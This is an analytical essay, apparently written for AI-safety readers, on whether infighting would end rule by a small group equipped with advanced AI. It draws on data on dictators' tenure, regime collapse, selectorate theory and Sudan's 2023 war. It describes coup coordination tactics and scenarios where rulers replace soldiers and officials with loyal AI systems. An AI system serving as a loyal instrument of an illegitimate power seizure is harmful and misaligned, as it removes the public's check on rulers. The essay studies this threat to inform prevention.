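# Infighting in small ruling groups, and whether AI would end it

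## What is the claim that small ruling groups tear themselves apart?

A few people can govern a country without answering to its voters. They may be officers who took power in a coup, the politburo (top committee) of a ruling party, or a dictator's relatives and old comrades. The political scientist Milan Svolik divides the threats to such governments into the problem of authoritarian control, which comes from the masses, and the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, which comes from the elites who share in ruling. The elites have been more dangerous. *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow, 2011) reports that members of the inner circle oust dictators far more often than opposition groups do.

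Some people draw a larger conclusion from this record. They hold that a small group could not keep a country for long, even with advanced AI at its disposal, because its members would turn on one another. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Small ruling groups usually split.
2. A split ends the group's rule or cripples it.
3. Advanced AI would not change this.

Each premise needs its own evidence. A long list of overthrown junta leaders supports the premise that groups split, but it doesn't show that a split is fatal, since a junta can dismiss its president and carry on governing. A group can also be crippled without losing power. If it has shot its best generals, it may stay in office for years and still be much easier to defeat. History alone cannot settle what AI would change, because every ruling group on record governed through human beings.

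The argument matters now because several researchers think that AI could remove the oldest limit on rule by a few, the need for many helpers. *AI-enabled coups*, the research group Forethought's summary of its own report, describes rulers who replace soldiers, civil servants and even fellow plotters with loyal AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the systems they use internally, also contrasts traditional coups, which need numerous conspirators, with AI-enabled ones, which a small group could run. Infighting is one reason people give for doubting that such a group would last. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives it little attention in its profile *Extreme power concentration*, which replies to five other arguments against working on the problem. *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a 2025 paper, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states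 less secure in the longer term, but for other reasons, including that the technology crosses borders easily and that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. If people are wrong to expect infighting to limit how long a seizure of power with AI would last, they are underrating a danger that could outlast those who caused it.

### Rivalry, purges and succession struggles

The group that can split is the ruling coalition, the people whose combined support keeps a government in power and who could remove its leader by withdrawing that support. Frantz and Ezrow place it in the party's ruling body where a single party governs, and in the junta, often with other senior officers, where the military governs. A junta is a small council, usually of officers, that rules jointly after seizing power. A dictator whom neither a party nor an army can restrain typically picks the members of the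 coalition himself. Nobody knows exactly how many supporters a dictator needs, and the number varies by regime.

A coalition can split when its members compete for the top position or for control of policy. In Argentina in 1981, members of the junta overthrew the military president, Roberto Viola, because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet.

A ruling group can also split through a purge, in which some members remove others by dismissal, arrest or killing. Walter Ulbricht, who led East Germany's ruling party, used purges and expulsions to increase his power, until opposition from other party members limited what he could achieve.

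A succession struggle begins when the leader dies or loses power and the remaining members compete to replace him. Stalin died in March 1953, and within a year his heirs had arrested and shot Lavrentiy Beria, the security police chief and one of the strongest contenders to succeed him.

These categories overlap. In 1978 Ghana's chief of staff, Frederick Akuffo, arrested the head of state, Ignatius Acheampong, and later took over his office. The arrest settled a rivalry, removed a member of the coalition and decided a succession.

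The grievances behind such cases are often ordinary. Frantz and Ezrow recount that Yakubu Gowon's colleagues overthrew him in Nigeria in 1975 because they found him indecisive and he no longer consulted the Supreme Military Council, and that Thai elites forced out Prime Minister Tanin Kraivixien in 1977 over his economic policies. A defender of the premise about AI can point out that colleagues may quarrel over consultation or economic policy whether clerks or machines staff the ministries. An opponent can reply that Gowon's colleagues were able to act on their grievance only because they held positions in an army of human soldiers.

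### Why nobody rules alone

Even the most powerful dictator has to delegate. Frantz and Ezrow quote the political scientist Paul Lewis, who argued that modern society and government are so complex that a ruler has to hand over some authority, and that the people who receive it form an elite just below him. The dictator cannot personally command every regiment, read every police file or collect the taxes. He relies on lieutenants, the human subordinates (commanders, police chiefs, administrators) who carry out his decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring, names two jobs for which a dictator needs supporters: administering the state and preventing popular uprisings. He also depends on lieutenants to tell him what is going on, because he sees very little of the country himself.

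Some lieutenants belong to the ruling coalition, but many do not. A provincial police chief works for the regime, but his resignation would not bring the leader down. The commander of the capital's garrison might well bring the leader down, and the leader needs a garrison there.

The power that makes a lieutenant useful to a ruler also makes him dangerous. Troops who can clear a square for the ruler can also surround his palace. A lieutenant can also do harm without attacking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, notes that a security apparatus with a grievance can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do it, and that organisations or individuals can refuse particular orders. Forethought makes the broader point that some power stays spread through society even under a dictatorship, because armies need personnel, governments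 need civil servants and economies need workers.

A ruler can be overthrown even if most of his commanders prefer him to any rival, because each officer obeys whoever he expects the other officers to obey. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Hardly anyone in an army wants to fight fellow soldiers, and everyone wants to be on the winning side. An unpopular government can therefore survive just because officers expect one another to obey it, and a plotter's main task is to change that expectation.

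Suppose a country has ten garrisons, and eight of the ten commanders would rather keep the present ruler. Each of the eight will fight for him only if he expects most of the others to fight as well. Before dawn, a plotter captures the radio station and announces that the army has taken over. The loyal commanders hear no denial, so each concludes that the rest have accepted the new government, and all eight stay in their barracks. The plotter has won with a small minority and without changing anybody's preferences. Davidson gives a similar case in which one tenth of the military is enough. He also describes a tactic that needs even less force. The plotter gathers the senior commanders, tells them that everyone in the room has already agreed to the coup, and waits for objections. When nobody objects, the silence persuades them that the others have agreed.

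So the ruler depends on what his lieutenants believe about one another, which he can't easily observe. In Frantz and Ezrow's account, lieutenants are more dangerous if they control troops, and if they belong to a common institution, such as a party or a professional army, that lets them bargain with the leader as a group. Members of a junta have both advantages. Party bosses share an institution but usually don't control troops. A dictator's hand-picked favourites have no organisation to unite them and often compete for his favour.

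A ruler can reduce the threat from his lieutenants by choosing weaker ones. Frantz and Ezrow argue that leaders who can choose their advisers freely pick people less likely to overthrow them, who also tend to be less competent. Advisers who owe their whole position to the ruler will avoid telling him anything he does not want to hear, which makes him more likely to misjudge everyone outside his staff.

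A leader who keeps gaining power over his colleagues may establish personal rule, in which the rest of the ruling coalition can no longer restrain or remove him. The economist Gordon Tullock conjectured that juntas tend to end up this way. Personal rule is an awkward case for the infighting argument because the group has split and all but one of its members have lost, yet a very small number of people still rule the country. Whether this counts as the end of the group's power depends on whether one is measuring how long the original group lasts or how long the country is ruled by so few people.

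### Three lengths of time

People who say that small ruling groups "do not last" often confuse three durations. Leader tenure is how long one person stays in charge. Regime duration is how long the same group keeps power under the same basic rules, even if its leader changes. The third is how long it takes the general public, rather than another set of officers, to regain power.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, built a data set of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, partly to distinguish between these things. They define a regime by its basic rules, formal and informal, which determine what interests the leadership group represents and whether those interests can constrain the dictator, so a coup may or may not end a regime. If the new leader comes from the old one's inner circle, they record only a change of leader. If officers from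 one ethnic group overthrow a military government dominated by another, they record a new regime, even though soldiers still rule. They use a separate measure for the public's return to power, the "spell", which is an unbroken period of authoritarian government that may contain several regimes in a row.

Egypt shows how much longer a regime can last than its leader. Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, a military officer and party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly took his place and stayed in office until 2011. The same leadership group kept governing under the same basic rules, and Egyptians outside it had no more say than before. A ruling group can also keep power when its own members remove the leader. When Gowon fell in Nigeria, other officers took charge, and civilians had to wait for power.

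The 1979 revolution in Iran abolished the monarchy, and a new elite of clerics and their allies arrested most of the shah's senior officials who were still in the country. Under the infighting argument, this would count as a defeat for a small ruling group, and it was one for the shah's circle. But Iranians outside both elites went from one autocracy to another, with no period of democracy in between.

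Geddes and colleagues calculate that a researcher who uses how long leaders stay in power to judge how long regimes last will underestimate the durability of autocracies by about 50 percent. Much of the evidence people associate with infighting, such as palace coups and deposed generals, is about leader tenure. It supports the premise that a split ends or cripples a group's rule only when combined with evidence that the regime falls with the leader.

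Infighting sometimes does bring down a regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that changes of leader can end a regime, and that a crisis is especially likely when a dictator who has personally concentrated great power dies. But a crisis at the top can still end with a deputy or a rival faction in charge, which doesn't return power to the people they govern.

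## How do small-group regimes end, and what replaces them?

Data on fallen leaders make rule by a few look much more fragile than data on fallen regimes do.

### How dictators lose office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik studied the leaders of dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. He concentrated on those who left office outside the rules, because they most plausibly left against their will. He excluded interim leaders and anyone who died naturally, lost an election, handed over to an heir or stepped down after a vote by a ruling body. That left 316 leaders, some of whom had held office for only a day.

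Svolik could establish how 303 of the leaders in his data lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Removal by insiders remains the most common cause even excluding leaders who lasted less than a year.

An "insider" here is anyone from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus, and Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev replacing Nikita Khrushchev in the Soviet Union in 1964 and officers overthrowing Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Colleagues on the party's top committee removed Khrushchev, which is infighting in the ordinary sense. The men who overthrew Nkrumah commanded soldiers and police for him but had never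 shared power with him. The 68 percent figure includes both kinds of removal, so it overstates how often a ruling coalition turned on its own leader.

The figure is also a share of irregular exits only. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016), a doctoral dissertation that uses Svolik's data, puts irregular exits at roughly two thirds of the total. Multiplying the two fractions suggests that insiders removed about 45 percent of all dictators, but a direct count gives a lower figure. *svolik_leader*, the documentation for a public copy of the data, reports 708 entries. Of the 641 with a classified exit, 390 (61 percent) left irregularly. Of the 643 exits with a recorded cause, 202 (31 percent) were coups, or about 35 percent if the 59 interim leaders are left out. The direct count is more reliable than a product of two rounded fractions, so a fair summary is that about one dictator in three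 lost power to a coup, more than twice the number who left through illness or natural death.

### What a median of three and a half years implies

McGovern reports that the median dictator in Svolik's data held office for three and a half years. The mean is higher, at 7.2 years, because a few leaders had very long tenures. Without the leaders who lasted less than a year, the median rises to six years.

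A median of 3.5 years sounds like strong evidence that nobody can hold on for long. To see how much it proves, suppose that every dictator faces the same risk *p* of losing office in every year. The share still in office after *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*. Half of them survive 3.5 years, so

(1 − *p*)^3.5 = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.18.

With a risk of 18 percent a year, about 2 percent of leaders would last 20 years and about 0.3 percent would last 30.

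About 10 percent of leaders last 20 years or more, five times as many as the constant risk predicts. The gap is also large at 30 years, where the constant risk predicts 0.3 percent, or about two leaders among the 708 entries. McGovern alone mentions four who ruled for 30 years or longer: Joseph Stalin, Muammar Qaddafi, Fidel Castro and János Kádár of Hungary. Others include Kim Il Sung in North Korea, Omar Bongo in Gabon and Gnassingbé Eyadéma in Togo.

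The risk must therefore fall with time. This could happen because a leader who survives gradually frees himself from his allies, as Svolik argued in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, or because the vulnerable leaders fall early and the secure ones remain in office. Either way, the median describes the prospects of a dictator who has just taken office and is of little use for judging those of one who has already ruled for fifteen years.

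The way leaders fall also changes with their time in power. According to figures McGovern takes from Svolik's book, coups removed 78 percent of the leaders who lost power after one to five years, 74 percent after six to ten, 52 percent after eleven to fifteen, and 12 percent after 25 to 30. These percentages probably cover a narrower set of exits than the public file, where coups make up under a third of the total, so the decline is more informative than the levels.

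McGovern also examined 149 dictators who took office in 1990 or later, when the superpowers were no longer propping up some rulers and undermining others. Their median tenure was 4.4 years, and 40 of them lasted less than a year. Among those who had lost power by the end of 2014, the median was just under two years, but that figure is misleading because it excludes leaders who were still in office when the data ended, including the most durable ones. Any list of fallen dictators leaves out such leaders too.

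Leaders who take power by coup seem to have shorter tenures than those who stage an "autocoup", meaning that they are already in office and extend their rule unconstitutionally. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* finds that coup leaders last about 5.4 years on average, while autocoup leaders last about 10.8 years after the autocoup. Part of the difference may come from selection, since a president who can override his own term limit has, unlike a new junta, already survived some time in office and probably brought the people around him under control.

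### Counting regimes instead

When a dictator falls, his successor is often someone who supported his government. In the public version of Svolik's data, 420 of the 688 leaders with a recorded affiliation had supported the previous government before taking power, typically as ministers, members of the governing party or relatives of the ruler. Only 80 had openly opposed it.

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compared the yearly rate at which leaders lost office with the rate at which the 280 regimes in their data collapsed. They sorted the regimes by who controlled policy, appointments and the security forces. A ruling party controls them in a dominant-party regime, and a royal family does in a monarchy. In a military regime, the officer corps controls them, and its senior members can restrain the leader. In a personalist regime, one man decides, whether or not he is an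 officer. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but they class his government as personalist because he had shut most of the military out of decisions.

| Type of regime | Leaders ousted per year | Regimes ending per year | Median regime duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | about 16–20% | about 13% | 8 years |
| Personalist | close to the regime rate | close to the leader rate | 8 years |
| Dominant-party | slightly above monarchies | well below the leader rate | roughly 23 years |
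| Monarchy | about 5% | about 2% | roughly 23 years |

The leader rates leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions. The eight-year median covers military and personalist regimes together. The 23-year figure is the median length of an unbroken spell of dictatorship in another data set. Geddes and colleagues describe it as similar to how long party regimes and monarchies last. Across all types, the median regime lasts 14 years, while leaders are ousted after about seven years on average.

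So estimating how often monarchies collapse from how often monarchs lose power would give a rate at least twice too high. If 2 percent of monarchies collapsed each year, about half would remain after 34 years. The risk may be even lower for a well-established royal house, if the risk to regimes falls with time as the risk to leaders does.

Juntas do much worse. They lose their leaders more often than any other type of regime, and for every 18 military leaders ousted, about 13 military regimes end. The two counts do not always refer to the same events, since a junta can also end by holding an election. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that juntas routinely replace their presidents and stay in power. Juntas are the best evidence for the infighting argument, and someone who had studied only Latin America in the 1970s could reasonably believe it.

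Officers in a junta can also give up power and go back to running an army, which most dictators can't do. Most military regimes end without coercion, through elections or rule changes made by the officers themselves, whereas force removes more than 80 percent of personalist regimes and more than 60 percent of dominant-party ones. This may be partly because personalist leaders fare worse after losing power, and so have more reason to fight to keep it. When democracy follows, 63 percent of ousted military leaders avoid exile, prison and death, compared with 36 percent of personalist leaders. The figure for personalist leaders falls to 16 percent if another dictatorship takes over. Juntas are therefore short-lived partly because officers find it easier to give up power, as well as because they fight among themselves.

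The mix of regimes has changed too. Military regimes peaked at the height of the Cold War and became rarer from the 1980s, while personalist regimes spread until they rivalled party rule as the most common form of autocracy. A dictatorship in 2010, the last year in the data, was less likely to be run by a committee of generals than one in 1975.

### What comes after a collapse

About 45 percent of leader changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of those collapses led to another autocracy. Democracy therefore followed fewer than 23 percent of all leader changes.

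Bolivia went through several of these changes in a few years, with one small group replacing another each time. General René Barrientos seized power in 1964 with a populist faction of the army and civilian allies. When he died in 1969, General Alfredo Ovando pushed aside his constitutional successor, a civilian, and installed a junta of top officers. In 1971 Colonel Hugo Banzer, backed by a right-wing faction and two political parties, overthrew the junta and set up a regime under his personal control. Geddes and colleagues count Barrientos's alliance, the junta and Banzer's government as three separate regimes.

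The odds that democracy follows depend heavily on the type of regime that fell. From 1946 to 2010, only military regimes were more likely to be followed by democracy than by another autocracy. Personalist regimes were the least likely of the three main types to lead to democracy. Of eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended, only Nepal replaced it with a democracy. Since 1990 the chances have improved, to about two in three after a dominant-party regime collapses and about one in two after a personalist one does.

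The chances of democracy also depend on how the regime fell. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases when the regime was ended by force, which includes uprisings, insurgencies and foreign invasions as well as coups. It followed in nearly three quarters of cases when elections or rule changes by insiders ended the regime. The comparison does not control for other differences between countries. For example, a poor state with a weak army and no organised parties may be prone both to violent collapse and to renewed dictatorship. Still, the pattern gives little reason to expect that conspirators who overthrow each other will leave the public in charge, since people who have just seized power by force are well placed to keep it.

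Research on democratisation seems to show that infighting can lead to democracy. In their 1986 study of transitions from authoritarian rule, Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime, mainly between hard-liners and soft-liners willing to open up the political system.

Their claim is about what precedes transitions, though, and the infighting argument needs a claim about what follows splits. Every transition could begin with a split even if only one split in ten led to a transition. The direction of cause is also open to dispute. Svolik points out that even in O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, the first push towards defection often comes from mass pressure for democracy. In Tunisia in 2011 the elites who had supported Zine El Abidine Ben Ali cooperated in a move towards democracy, but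 only after weeks of protests had driven him out of the country. Without a public able to threaten them, it isn't clear why soft-liners would go soft. (Tunisia's democracy lasted about a decade, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and began to rule by decree.)

### Sudan, 2021 onwards

Sudan is the clearest recent case of a small ruling group destroying itself. Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled since a coup in 1989, built up a paramilitary organisation, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), out of militias from the western region of Darfur, partly as a counterweight to the army. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF removed him together. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the army's commander, became head of a council that shared power with civilians, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the RSF's commander, became his deputy.

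On 25 October 2021 the two generals ended that arrangement. Soldiers detained the civilian prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, and Burhan dissolved the government. Protests continued, foreign donors suspended aid, and in December 2022 the generals signed a framework agreement to return the government to civilians. It required the RSF to merge into the army but left the timetable and the chain of command for later talks, in which the army wanted the merger finished in about two years and the RSF wanted ten.

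The dispute was as much about survival as about dates. Burhan had to treat Dagalo as a partner because Dagalo had his own troops. Once those troops took orders from the army, Dagalo would have been unable to enforce anything Burhan had promised him. Burhan faced another decade with a second army in his capital. Both sides moved forces into position, and on 15 April 2023 they began fighting in Khartoum. They had ruled together for just under eighteen months since the coup.

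The war drove more than ten million people from their homes. The army's government withdrew to Port Sudan on the Red Sea and did not retake the capital until March 2025. The RSF and its allies proclaimed a rival government that year, and in October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the last major city in Darfur that the army still held. By then the fighting had lasted two and a half years, and neither general had given way to an elected government.

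Sudan is strong evidence that small ruling groups split and that a split can cripple them, but it offers no evidence that the public gains as a result. It also shows that counting fallen dictators can miss the most destructive way for a ruling group to break up. Burhan was Sudan's leader both the day before the war began and the day after, so a table of leaders' exits would have no entry for April 2023. Svolik's data also leave out leaders who hold office only in name during a major civil war.

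### Plots that never enter the data

A still larger gap in the record is the conspiracies that failed before anyone acted. McGovern lists what plotters have to do in secret: find one another, agree on a single challenger, assign roles, check that they have enough resources, and promise credibly to carry out the plan and share the spoils. A plot can fail at any of these stages. For example, an officer may sound out a colleague, dislike the answer and drop the subject, leaving no record for historians to find.

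The missing cases strengthen one premise of the infighting argument, that small ruling groups split often, and weaken another, that splits bring down regimes. In an invented example, ruling groups have 100 serious splits. In 40 of them, the plotters lose their nerve or cannot agree on a candidate. In another 30, the leader finds out and purges them. In the last 30, they remove him, and 45 percent of those removals, or about 14, bring down the regime. A researcher with a list of fallen leaders would count only 30 splits and conclude that nearly half of splits end the regime, when the actual rate is about 14 percent.

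Plotters also tend to act when they expect to win, so the success rate of actual coups is a poor guide to what would have happened if every disgruntled general had tried. A leader may face few attempts simply because he looks secure, so his long tenure is not proof that his colleagues were content.

Leaders also respond to threats that never materialise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that rulers liberalise when the masses are the greater danger and concentrate power when the danger comes from elites. They estimate each leader's risk of revolution and coup from characteristics such as his health, so their test does not depend on a revolt or coup having happened. If they are right, a country may have had no coups because its ruler saw one coming and changed the rules in time. Such a regime would look calm in both data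 sets even though the rivalry inside it had already changed who held power.

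## Why would a handful of supporters stay loyal?

A general tempted to join a coup has to consider what will happen to him if it succeeds. The new leader will need generals but may prefer different ones. According to selectorate theory, a mathematical account of how leaders stay in office, this worry is the main thing holding small ruling coalitions together. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presented the central model, and *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) gave the fullest statement of the theory. If the theory is right, a ruling group can be stable because it is small, which is the opposite of what the infighting argument assumes.

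### What a defector risks

The theory uses two numbers to describe any political system. The selectorate, S, is the number of people who have some formal chance of becoming an essential supporter of a leader. The winning coalition, W, is the number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a direct presidential election, S is all adults and W is about half of them. In a one-party state, S might be several million party members and W a few dozen officials and commanders.

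The leader can spend his budget on public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to his coalition. He keeps whatever is left. The 2002 article illustrates the choice with a budget of $1,000 that could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead offer each of them $100 in cash, which they would prefer. If he needs 100 supporters, he can offer only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good. Members of small coalitions therefore receive mostly private rewards, and a member who leaves loses almost all the benefits he had.

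A challenger then makes a rival offer. He needs W supporters of his own and must leave the leader with fewer than W. Because he gets nothing if he fails, he is willing to promise his supporters the whole budget in the first year. The leader can keep his supporters for much less, because they also care about later years.

Every leader likes some potential supporters more than others, for reasons such as friendship or shared ideology. Nobody knows the challenger's preferences until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people he likes best, and each person who helped him take power has only a W/S chance of being included. He can promise to keep them all, but they cannot hold him to it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to honor it after gaining power. The incumbent doesn't have this problem because he has already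 chosen the people he wants.

### The price of loyalty

In the published model, the leader spends the smallest amount *m* that leaves his least attached supporter indifferent between him and the challenger. With the value of staying loyal on the left and the value of defecting on the right, the condition is:

v(*m*, W) + *a* = (1 − δ) · v(R, W) + δ · [(W/S) · v(*m*, W) + (1 − W/S) · u(*m*, W)]

Here v(*m*, W) is what a coalition member gains when the leader spends *m* in the best way on a coalition of size W, and u(*m*, W) is the value of the public goods alone, which is all that people outside the coalition receive. The supporter's personal attachment to the leader is *a*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much next year's rewards count compared with this year's.

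A simplified version, which is not in the article, shows how the condition works. Suppose that there are no public goods, that supporters value money in proportion to its amount, and that nobody has any personal attachment to the leader. Then v(*m*, W) is just *m*/W, u and *a* are zero, and the condition reduces to

*m* = (1 − δ)R / (1 − δW/S).

With a budget of 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a coalition of ten, the formula gives these results:

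| Selectorate (S) | Chance that a new leader keeps a defector | Leader's total spending | Each supporter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 50% | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 10 |

A supporter in the middle row receives 1.82 a year if he stays loyal. Each year counts for nine tenths of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 18.2 to him. If he defects, he gets 10 at once, his tenth of the challenger's budget, and a 50 percent chance of receiving 1.82 a year from the following year, which is worth another 8.2. Both choices are worth 18.2, so the leader has paid him just enough to stay loyal.

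The last row needs a correction because the published condition holds only when W is no more than (S + 1)/2. With S = 10 that limit is 5.5, and the row has W = 10. The article has a separate solution for such cases. Under its rules, a leader stays until a challenger has W supporters, so a challenger who needs all ten fails if even one refuses. The leader only has to keep one of them, which costs him about 1.1 under the same simplifications.

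How much a leader must spend to keep a junta of ten indispensable men loyal depends on what happens when one of them walks out. If the government carries on until all ten agree on a replacement, the leader can hold power very cheaply. But if any one of them can bring the government down alone, perhaps because his troops would follow only him, the leader has to satisfy all ten. None of them fears exclusion, because any successor would need him too, so the leader must spend the full 100 to match the challenger's offer. Even that may be too little, since a plotter who only wants to break up the government could spend his whole budget on bribing one member. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that leaders in this position would recruit more supporters than they need, as a cushion, but a junta that already includes everyone who matters has nobody left to recruit. Burhan faced something like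 this in Sudan, where he could formally dismiss Dagalo but couldn't give the RSF to a more dependable officer.

A small coalition is loyal when its members are easy to replace and care about the future. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the leader in the top row must spend about 50 instead of 10, even though he could replace his supporters a hundred times over. Supporters who expect the regime to collapse soon will put less weight on future rewards and more on the challenger's cash.

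The leader does best with a small W and a large S, but his supporters want a small S, because they earn 1.8 each when twenty people could do their jobs and 1.0 when a thousand could. Members of a ruling coalition therefore have a reason to resist a leader who lets newcomers into it, even if the newcomers are no threat to him.

### Party states, juntas and royal houses

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that the ideal system for a leader is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Universal suffrage gives almost everyone a very small chance of entering the coalition one day, while rigging ensures that the leader never needs many of them at once. A provincial party secretary in such a state knows that thousands of party members would like his post and could fill it.

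A junta draws its supporters from a much smaller pool, the senior officers. It may need most of them, and training a new general takes decades. A royal house also has a small selectorate of relatives and aristocrats. The formula therefore predicts that leaders of party states can keep their supporters loyal with small rewards, while leaders of juntas and royal houses must give large ones.

The prediction holds for juntas, which lose their leaders more often than any other type of regime in Geddes and colleagues' data, but not for royal houses, which lose theirs least often.

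The theory has two possible answers. One is that relatives may have a strong personal attachment to the ruler, a large *a* in the condition, so smaller rewards are enough to keep them loyal. The other is that a king and his very small court agree on keeping it small, since every new member dilutes the others' rewards. Neither answer is very satisfying. The published results assume that attachments are weak, and anyone can explain a durable dynasty afterwards by supposing that its members were fond of one another. In a largely favourable review of the 2003 book, the Independent Institute similarly complained that the book sometimes shows that historical events are consistent with the model instead of deducing them from it.

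Other theories also predict that party states will outlast juntas. Geddes argues that juntas are shorter-lived because of what officers want. Some generals see their time in politics as temporary, and most care about the unity of the armed forces. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* rejects that explanation and assumes that all dictators want to survive in office while extracting as much as they can. It argues that party regimes last longer because a party can make a dictator's promises to share power believable. This is nearly the reverse of selectorate theory, in which supporters stay because the challenger's promises are worthless. All three accounts fit the finding that party states outlast juntas, so that finding isn't evidence for one over the others.

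### Do leaders with small coalitions last longer?

In the formal model no leader loses office, because he can always match the challenger. The prediction about survival needs the extra assumption that a leader who spends less in normal times has more in reserve for a crisis. The 2002 article presents this assumption as speculation. In the simplified example, the leader keeps about 90 of his 100 when S is 1,000 and about 82 when S is 20.

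Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, tested the prediction on Archigos, a data set that records when and how national leaders entered and left office. They estimated how the risk of removal changed with time in office, using 5,831 observations in their basic analysis. If a leader died of natural causes or retired because of illness, they stopped the observation at that point and did not count it as a removal.

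They could not count supporters, so they scored each country on indirect signs. W rises by 0.25 for each of four conditions the country meets: the regime is not military, the chief executive does not inherit office or win it in a rigged and unopposed election, recruitment to that office is open, and parties compete. S is 0 if there is no legislature, 0.5 if the legislature is unelected, and 1 if it is elected.

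The estimated immediate effect of W was statistically insignificant, but leaders with small coalitions gained an advantage over time. The risk of removal was proportional to *t*^(*p* − 1), where *t* is time in office and *p* was 0.548 for the smallest coalitions and 0.991 for the largest. Between the first month and the end of the fifth year, *t* grows sixtyfold. The risk falls to 60^(−0.452), or about 16 percent of its starting level, for a leader with the smallest coalition, and to about 96 percent for one with the largest.

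The theory predicts this pattern if supporters need time to learn whether a new leader means to keep them. Until they know, each has a reason to desert before the leader replaces him. But the early fall of weak dictators could also produce the pattern, as it could the falling risk in Svolik's data. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let the decline in risk vary with coalition size, but they can't observe how secure each supporter felt, so their result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

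Leaders with larger selectorates did survive longer. The coefficient on S was −0.899, which means a leader with an elected legislature faced about 41 percent of the risk of a similar leader with none. But dictators who hold legislative elections usually have a party to win them, and a party might protect a leader by making him share power credibly, as the rival theory holds. The estimate can't separate this effect from that of a larger selectorate.

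Each extra year of age also raised a small-coalition leader's risk of removal by about 4 percent, but it made no detectable difference for large-coalition leaders. This fits the theory well, because an old dictator cannot credibly promise many more years of rewards. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halved the risk for small-coalition leaders. The same amount of oil income cut it by about 20 percent, although that estimate was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included foreign aid.

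In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that the total benefits leaders provide fall the longer they rule, while private rewards make up a growing share. A leader whose supporters have become surer of their places should be able to give them less. But he might also give them less because they have lost the power to punish him, which would make his position more secure but not necessarily theirs.

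### Can anyone measure W?

The best-known criticism of the evidence came from Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*. The 2003 book had claimed that coalition size explained government policy better than democracy did, which meant its analysis had to control for democracy. Instead of a country's democracy score, it used only the part of the score that W and S could not predict. This credited W with everything it had in common with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that it gave W the same estimated effect as leaving democracy out altogether.

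They then reran the regressions with the actual scores. Of 70 published coefficients, 28 lost statistical significance and another five were significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For example, the book's estimate was that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy compared with the smallest, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large.

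In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for aspects of democracy other than coalition size, and maintained that coalition size still predicts public goods and private benefits.

This dispute concerns schools, taxes and corruption. Clarke and Stone re-examined the book's two chapters on policy, not its work on leaders' survival, so they did not refute the claim that small coalitions stay loyal. But one of their findings is a serious problem for that claim. In the book's data, W and the ratio W/S have a correlation of 0.99, so statistically they are almost the same variable. According to the theory, a party state and a junta have a similar W, and the whole difference between them comes from their very different S. Data in which the ratio hardly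 ever moves separately from W provide little evidence about that difference. *Leader Survival* avoids the ratio by entering S on its own, but its average S is 0.87 out of 1. Because S has only three possible scores, at least about three quarters of the observations must have had the maximum.

The scores are also too coarse to describe a small ruling group. W has five possible values, and none of its four components is a count of people. A politburo of eight and one of forty would get the same score if their countries had the same formal institutions. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors called the measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to test broad tendencies. When Clarke and Stone substituted a different measure of W/S, two results supported the theory, ten contradicted it and 17 were insignificant.

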